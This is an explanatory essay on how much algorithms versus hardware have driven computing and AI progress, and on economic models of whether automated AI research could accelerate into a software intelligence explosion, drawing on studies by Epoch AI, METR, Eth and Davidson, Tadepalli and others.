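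The comparison with hardware depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Items in the problem | Typical (median) yearly improvement | Share of problems where algorithms improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Better algorithms have made finding the closest match in a collection about 15 times faster for a hundred items, but about 4 million times faster for a hundred million. The typical algorithm has improved more than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items or more.

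Grace found fairly smooth progress from year to year, whereas Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps, because they measured different things. Grace looked at programs, such as those for chess and planning, that combine many techniques and that developers adjust constantly. Sherry and Thompson counted only changes that alter how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. After the first algorithm for a problem, such changes happened fewer than twice on average.

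### How fast do language models become more efficient?

Researchers can rarely retrain old language models at today's scale, because each training run can cost many millions of dollars. Instead, they usually compare models that developers have already trained, which differ in algorithms, data and computing power all at once.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) began by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, and that a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal. Enough models had scores on several tests to link all 38, so the researchers could compare models that had no test in common.

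They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it:

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the method. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe but differed in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would require multiplying training compute, *F*, by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. By this estimate, a developer needs about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability.

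The factor is very uncertain. It is 4 using only the LLaMA 2 models and 20 using only the LLaMA 3.1 models, and plausible values across the three families range from 1 to 50. If extra compute helps less than the researchers think, better methods must explain more of the progress, and the factor would be higher.

Training compute for notable models has also grown quickly, by about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). With *k* at 0.168, that growth adds about 0.24 units of capability a year, compared with 0.30 from better methods. The sum is close to the 0.55 units a year by which leading models improved. On this estimate, slightly more than half of the progress came from better methods. That share varies less than the efficiency factor does. It is about 47 percent with the LLaMA 2 value of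 *k* and about 73 percent with the LLaMA 3.1 value.

#### Catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives a much higher estimate, based on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. For each level on a widely used index of test scores, it identifies the least training compute any model had needed to reach that level, and tracks how this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was a fall of about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a value between 2-fold and 200-fold.

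Results for single levels ran from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on the full post took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The author agreed that no particular number deserves much confidence, but pointed out that most of the low results were still above an older estimate of 3-fold a year. That seems a fair defence of the claim that progress was faster than the older estimate, but not of any claim about how much faster.

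Catching up can be easier than leading because a small model can learn from the answers of a large "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute already used to train the teacher. The developer of the most capable model has no better teacher to copy, so catch-up figures overstate how much a leading developer gains.

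### Do the gains appear only on large computers?

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that total efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced the gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without a series of well-known ones. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. When they added rough estimates from other research for the inventions they didn't test, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

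They attribute most of the gap to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The first was replacing LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The second was a better rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text.

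Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the better budgeting rule 3.7-fold, and everything else together about 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings, more than ten of which come from the first two changes. For a developer with a very small budget, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

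The LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of a 2023 training budget, so a small error in the slope becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. The researchers also admit that better settings might have improved their LSTMs, since few people have tried to scale them up. But the basic finding, that the transformer's advantage grew with model size, doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

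### Better algorithms or better data?

Researchers often calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren argues that the name is misleading because much of that improvement may come from better training text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with published methods and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These results may not apply to the largest models. A small model has less capacity to spare for useless text, so careful selection helps it more. Many improvements to methods also keep very large training runs from breaking down rather than saving compute.

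Training a model on better text is more like giving a student a better education than a better brain. The student learns more per hour of study, but people improved the textbooks, and the way the student learns may not have changed. The trained model may still think better afterwards, as an educated person often does. So a 6-fold yearly gain does not measure only improvements in cognitive algorithms.

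The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The last column gives the ranges the researchers reported, which don't all mean the same thing.

| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on many tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level | 20-fold (overall guess) | 2 to 200 |
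| Epoch AI | All training, judged from many studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to large budgets | 2.1-fold | not given as a yearly range |
| Patel and Han | Small models, methods and text together | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Most of these figures cover little of the training that follows a model's first, general stage, including training to reason at length, because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes. Tests can also exaggerate progress if developers train their models to do well on them.

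### Why nobody can divide the credit exactly

Credit is hard to divide between algorithms and hardware because the speed-up from a new algorithm can depend on how many items it processes. Suppose an old method needs *n*² steps to process *n* items, and a new one needs 100*n*. The table shows how many items each can process in a second.

| | Old computer (1 million steps per second) | New computer (100 million steps per second) |
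|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| New method | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Together, the new method and the new computer increase the number of items a thousandfold. If the computer arrives first, it brings a tenfold gain and the method then brings a hundredfold gain. If the method arrives first, it brings only a tenfold gain and the computer then brings a hundredfold gain. Neither order is more correct. On a computer that managed 10,000 steps a second, both methods would handle 100 items, and nobody would have had a reason to adopt the new one.

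Transformers behave like the new method in this example. A developer who had invented nothing since 2017 and only trained larger transformers every year would have seen their advantage over LSTMs grow every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern transformers, trained with ever more compute, becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but keeps a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

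Gains from several improvements can also overlap, making the combined gain smaller than the product of the separate ones. Gundlach and colleagues got a 7.9-fold improvement over an LSTM when they combined the changes they had tested, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7. Patel and Han's yearly figure implies a combined gain of about 15-fold over six years, far below the 44-fold implied by their separate factors for text and methods.

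Hardware also helps researchers find better algorithms. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computing had stayed as expensive as it once was, most of the clever inventions would not have happened, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. Even if a new program runs well on an old computer, researchers who had only such computers might not have discovered it. This argument is hard to test, but it fits the finding about transformers, whose full value would have been difficult to see in small experiments.

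### More processors or faster ones?

Hardware gains in these comparisons can also come from sources other than speed. At 4.1-fold a year, training compute grows about 1.3 million-fold in ten years, while Moore's law gives 32-fold. Most of the difference comes from developers using more chips, running them for longer and choosing chips that do more calculations at once. The speed at which chips carry out successive steps nearly stopped rising around 2004, as Yudkowsky noted. Of his four investments, recent hardware growth is mainly in larger minds and more of them.

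The simplex algorithm is hard to divide among processors because each step moves from one possible plan to a better one next to it, and so needs the result of the step before. KDnuggets' *The Algorithm that Runs the World Can Now Run More of It* (2014), an article promoting a commercial version that uses several processors, claims that medium and large problems often run about 30 percent faster on average and at best twice as fast. These gains are small, even though the seller had an incentive to choose favourable examples.

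Language models have benefited much more from parallel hardware, partly because of the transformer, the most important recent algorithm. It was valuable partly because it needed less serial speed. During training, an LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a passage at the same time. This saves time on parallel hardware even if the number of operations stays the same, so Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, which count operations, don't include the saving.

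The production-planning problem is better evidence than language models for comparing algorithms with speed itself. The fifteen-year comparison ended in 2003, just before single processors stopped getting much faster, so a large part of the thousandfold hardware gain was probably an increase in serial speed. Cook adds that larger memories also contributed a great deal to such gains, because huge problems can now stay in memory. The gain from algorithms was 43 times the gain from hardware, but this is a single problem in a field that improved unusually quickly.

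### The same ability for less, or a new ability?

Reaching the same performance with less computation resembles an increase in speed more than an increase in quality. Distillation is a clear example because it lets developers reproduce an existing level of ability with less computation but, as Epoch AI points out, doesn't help those who already train the largest models reach a higher level.

Algorithmic gains also only partly resemble gains in speed, because most of these estimates concern training. A model that took a sixth of the compute to train does not necessarily answer questions any faster.

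A developer can turn the saving into quality by spending the same budget as before and training a better model. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, though the figure could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on their scale, so at 0.3 units a year, better methods would produce a little more than half of that improvement in a year.

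An efficiency factor means little when a new method can do something the old one could not do with any realistic amount of computation. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses this problem in image recognition. An earlier study had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, fell 44-fold. If the target had been easier, early programs could have reached it with a little more compute, and algorithms would have seemed to matter less. If it had been much harder, early programs might have needed an almost unlimited amount, and algorithms would have seemed to explain nearly everything. Average efficiency gains therefore tend to miss improvements in quality or be distorted by them.

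### Gains are not returns

Yudkowsky's expectation is about returns on investment, but these comparisons all measure gains, and hardly any measure what was invested to achieve them. Suppose better methods increase efficiency 6-fold in a year while training compute grows 4-fold. Algorithms were by far the better investment if the research cost a tenth as much as the extra chips, but probably the worse one if it cost ten times as much. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of one intelligent person's time produces, but she found effort generally harder to measure than results, and most of her data covers only results.

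Still, the record is strong evidence that better algorithms, as well as better hardware, made computers more capable. In many fields, algorithms contributed about as much as hardware, and in a few they contributed far more. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that better algorithms can produce large gains. It gives less support to the claim that they will generally produce larger gains than speed, because hardware contributed more for most textbook problems of moderate size, and serial speed has grown too little since about 2004 to offer much of a comparison.

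The dependence on scale is a particular problem for his scenario, because he supposes that a machine would begin by rewriting its own code. If most improvements need ever larger training runs to be useful, a machine with a fixed amount of computing power would run out of them sooner than past trends suggest. Better data might not have this limit, and a machine might also find methods that work well at its existing scale. It might find them more easily than people have, but we can't judge that from this record, because human researchers made all the gains in it up to 2023 with little help from machines.

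It is also unclear whether thinking is a problem for which algorithms can still improve much. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some of the problems with no progress already had the best possible algorithm, and that others had received little attention. Mathematicians have proved that sorting a list by comparing pairs of items requires at least a certain number of comparisons. Nobody has a comparable proof for scientific research or planning, so we don't know how far the methods now used by brains or machines are from the best ones.

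## When AI does AI research, does speed or quality of thought count for more?

Until about 2023, people made almost all the improvements in AI. AI systems now do part of the research behind their successors. If they come to do most of it, both their speed and the quality of their thinking will affect how fast AI improves. Economists study this with an equation for technological growth that they first used for human researchers. The number of researchers and the speed at which they work are easy to include in the equation, but the quality of their thinking is harder to include.

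### From research effort to progress

Research usually gets harder as a field advances, so the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain each year. Adding researchers also helps less than proportionally, because many of them try the same ideas at the same time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation that combines the two effects. We can write it as:

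*g* = *δ* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *g* is its growth rate, *R* is the amount of research effort, and *δ* is a scaling constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once the technology is four times as good, the same effort produces half as much growth. The exponent λ measures the penalty for working in parallel, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress.

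Speed avoids this penalty, because a fast researcher can use each discovery to make the next. A researcher who thinks four times as fast can make up to four times as much progress if she never has to wait for an experiment. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs sixteen times as many ordinary researchers to match a fourfold increase in speed.

Suppose a lab's computers can run a hundred copies of an AI researcher at normal speed, and running one copy ten times faster takes ten times the computing power. With λ at 0.5, the lab can use the same computers in very different ways.

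| Copies | Speed of each copy | Progress, compared with one copy at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | normal | 10 times |
| 10 | 10 times normal | 32 times |
| 1 | 100 times normal | 100 times |

In practice a lab can't replace all its copies with a single very fast one, because a language model writes its tokens one after another and extra chips can speed up one copy only so much. The benefit also depends on λ. If λ were 1, there would be no penalty and all three arrangements would make the same progress.

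The equation has no natural place for quality. Economists usually count a better researcher as several ordinary ones, which means that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The assumption also applies the parallel penalty to quality, so making every researcher four times as good would only double progress, even though an excellent researcher doesn't duplicate her own work.

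We could instead let quality multiply progress directly, as speed does. Neither version describes a researcher who has ideas the others would never have had. So we can't determine from the equation alone whether quality matters more than speed, because the answer depends on how we put quality into it.

### Does each improvement pay for the next?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that can do all the research needed to improve AI software, while the supply of computers stays fixed. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where progress then keeps getting faster.

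Their simplest example uses the same arithmetic as the series of faster chips, but in months instead of years. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, though each one works no faster. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, all the doublings together take eight months.

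Growth accelerates only if each software doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson express this condition with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. When *r* is 1, the work doubles each time and growth is steady. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

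Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and an unlimited number would fit into less than three months. Physical limits would eventually stop the series, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to be just above human level.

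Researchers can estimate *r* from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew.

| Field | Estimate of *r* | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Eth and Davidson |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 | Eth and Davidson |
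| Language models | 1.9 (range 1.1 to 3.2) | Tadepalli |
| Programs for logic puzzles | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Eth and Davidson |

The last figure comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by the 7 percent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees. It is especially rough because few programmers work on better algorithms.

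Most of these estimates measure efficiency and leave out improvements in what the software can do. Eth and Davidson guess that such improvements could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. For example, growth would slow if *r* were 0.8 for efficiency alone, but if every doubling of efficiency also came with a gain in ability worth another doubling, *r* would be 1.6 and growth would accelerate. Eth and Davidson also allow up to another factor of two for gains that multiply with better training, such as methods that let a model think faster.

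Whether an explosion can be sustained may also depend on whether a lab uses better software to run more copies or to run them faster. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7. If each doubling of efficiency lets the lab run twice as many copies, research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.5 but difficulty rises by a factor of 2^0.7, so growth slows by about 13 percent with every doubling. If the lab instead runs the same number of copies twice as fast, they make progress twice as fast at a given difficulty, and growth speeds up by about 23 percent with every doubling even after the rise in difficulty. Faster copies could therefore sustain an explosion in this case, as long as they didn't have to wait for anything.

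Eth and Davidson also show how low-quality thinking can offset an advantage in numbers. The computers that train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do only as much research as a few thousand experts.

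### Can a fast AI make up for what it can't do?

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that *r* combines, capability and efficiency. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that an AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Running more copies, running them faster and doing the same task better all count as efficiency.

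People have to do the remaining tasks, which limits what efficiency can achieve. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well extra work on one research task can replace work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of AI automation. The table applies his formula to an AI with unlimited speed.

| Share of tasks the AI can do | Largest possible gain in research, elasticity 0 | Largest possible gain, elasticity 0.61 |
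|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |

When the elasticity is zero, this is the ordinary bottleneck formula. Increasing the AI's share from 50 to 90 percent raises the limit, which no increase in speed can do.

Greater capability without greater efficiency can't produce an explosion either, because computing power still limits how much work the AI can do. Suppose a lab employs a thousand researchers, and its computers can do the work of another thousand. However many kinds of task the AI learns, it only spreads the same computing power over more of them, so the lab can't produce more than two thousand researchers' work. In this model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve faster than research gets harder.

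To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power.

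His central estimate of the return on research is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must be above 1 for an explosion, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of draws. In 37 percent, only the return for capability was above 1, and in 7 percent, only the return for efficiency was. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

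Tadepalli's categories don't match the distinction between speed and quality, so these results don't show that speed counts for more. He would class an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient, because people can already do that task. His model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. The high figure for capability also depends on the assumption that the lengths of 96 test tasks resemble those of real research tasks. METR chose the test tasks to measure AI systems, and they may leave out kinds of research that are hard to test.

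### Running out of experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its products, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly lead to a product. If experiments limit progress, faster researchers will spend most of their time waiting for them.

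In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well thinking can replace computing power in AI research. In their main model, thinking replaces it easily, and an intelligence explosion could continue without more computers. Their alternative model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. The elasticity of substitution then falls to about zero, which means that extra thinking achieves little unless computing power grows in proportion.

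The two models lead to opposite answers because they rest on different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be informative. If a small AI model can show whether an idea works, then better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and a lab can run more experiments every year on the same computers. If an experiment is convincing only when it is close to the size of the best current model, then experiments must grow as fast as the models do. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research computing and wages. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

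Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around the shortage. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers could also concentrate on improvements that need little training, such as better prompts or better programs for connecting a model to its tools. But predicting how a familiar design will perform at a larger size is easier than finding out whether a new design will work at that size. For example, small experiments would have understated the value of transformers.

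Past progress may also have depended on growing computing power because each increase let researchers try methods that nobody could test before, and some of those were easy to find. With a fixed supply of computers, researchers would have no new scale to explore. For these reasons, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

Training the next system also causes delay, since the longest runs take months. A lab can shorten them by giving up some of the possible improvement in quality. If training becomes thirty times more efficient, the lab could finish in a third of the time and still train a better model with ten times as much effective computing power. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

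### Research taste

When experiments are scarce, a researcher's choice of which to run matters more. Skill in choosing questions and experiments, called research taste, is clearly a matter of quality of thought rather than speed.

Suppose a lab has enough computers to run a hundred experiments a month, and two of those experiments lead to improvements. If its researchers think ten times faster but choose experiments no better, the lab can still run only a hundred and still gets two improvements. If they instead choose well enough that ten experiments succeed, the lab makes five times as much progress with the same computers.

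Speed can partly replace taste. Eth and Davidson expect plentiful AI researchers to remove bugs before an experiment runs, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the result is clear. If bugs spoil thirty of the hundred experiments, careful checking could raise the number of successes from two to nearly three, but no further, because no bugs would be left to remove.

Improvements in taste alone could keep progress accelerating if they came quickly enough. Suppose a lab runs experiments at a fixed rate, and each doubling of software takes 1.5 times as many experiments of average value as the last. Progress accelerates only if each doubling also makes the AI's choices of experiments more than 1.5 times as productive. If each doubling also halved the compute an experiment needs, the lab could run twice as many experiments in the same time, and progress would accelerate even if taste stayed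 the same.

The success rate can't exceed 100%, which in this example would be a fiftyfold gain, although better taste might also lead to larger improvements from each success. Tadepalli notes that superhuman research taste is prominent in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts how AI will develop.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes the return on research equal to 1. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double the productivity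 of AI research, which works out to an increase of about 15 percent per point.

The paper uses engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate an actual gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about 50 percent. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

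This conclusion depends heavily on the two growth rates. The first row below uses the paper's rates, and the others apply the same formula to different rates.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 25% |
| 10-fold | 6-fold | 12% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If that is right and research effort only triples, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that AI used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the gain needed.

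Their figures also allow a rough comparison between making the AI smarter and running more copies of it. They estimate that one extra point of ability helps research as much as running about 16 to 35 percent more copies. The 4.5 points gained by doubling training efficiency would then be equivalent to having two to four times as many copies. Doubling the efficiency of running the existing model would only double the number of copies, so on this estimate a smarter model helps at least as much as one that is more efficient to run.

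The comparison with speed is closer. With λ at 0.5, two to four times as many copies make 1.4 to 2 times as much progress. Doubling the speed of every copy could also double progress if the copies never had to wait. The estimate combines two studies of different tasks and older models. It also assumes that more copies can always make up for less ability, which Tadepalli rejects.

The same model casts some doubt on the figure of 9 percent. The gain from one more point also depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. If that share is a tenth, an extra point raises total research by only 1.5 to 3 percent. A gain of 9 percent would need a share of 30 to 60 percent. Companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on AI researchers is probably still small compared with spending on people and experiments. Either the engineers overestimate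 how much AI helps them, or ability is worth more copies than the older studies suggest.

### What AI contributes to research now

Most of the evidence for large gains comes from the companies that build the systems or from their users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from writing code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues collect self-reported figures. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also reported that the code its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

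The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, since the studies of software teams found that much of the extra code never led to more releases. Surveys have a similar problem, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may not discover anything sooner. The upward trend is more convincing than any individual figure.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' own tests show that recent models generally beat people on optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But the models often fail at complex debugging. In one study they cite, reviewers rated AI research ideas highly compared with human ones, though such ratings are weaker evidence than successful experiments. Another study found that AI had weaknesses in both research taste and the ability to carry out research.

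METR has compared AI and human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Contestants said in interviews that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

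METR then gave six AI models the highly optimized program from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000. They made only small contributions. At METR's estimated average cost of human improvements, the same money would pay for about a 4 percent gain, although that average includes earlier improvements that were probably easier to find. The contest should suit a fast thinker, because the contest's model is small and the result is a measured time. The results suggest that the AI models lacked good new ideas more than they lacked time to test them.

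Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot can pick the low fruit but can't reach the higher branches. We can extend the comparison to speed. If a tree has a hundred apples and the robot can reach thirty, a robot ten times faster will pick the same thirty in a tenth of the time. A taller robot might reach sixty. Speed therefore helps a great deal at first but very little once the low fruit is gone.

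This could make AI progress come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result cheaply, but some improvements of that kind are limited in size. If the code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code can make the model run only twice as fast. A new model design might bring a much larger gain, but testing it takes longer and costs more.
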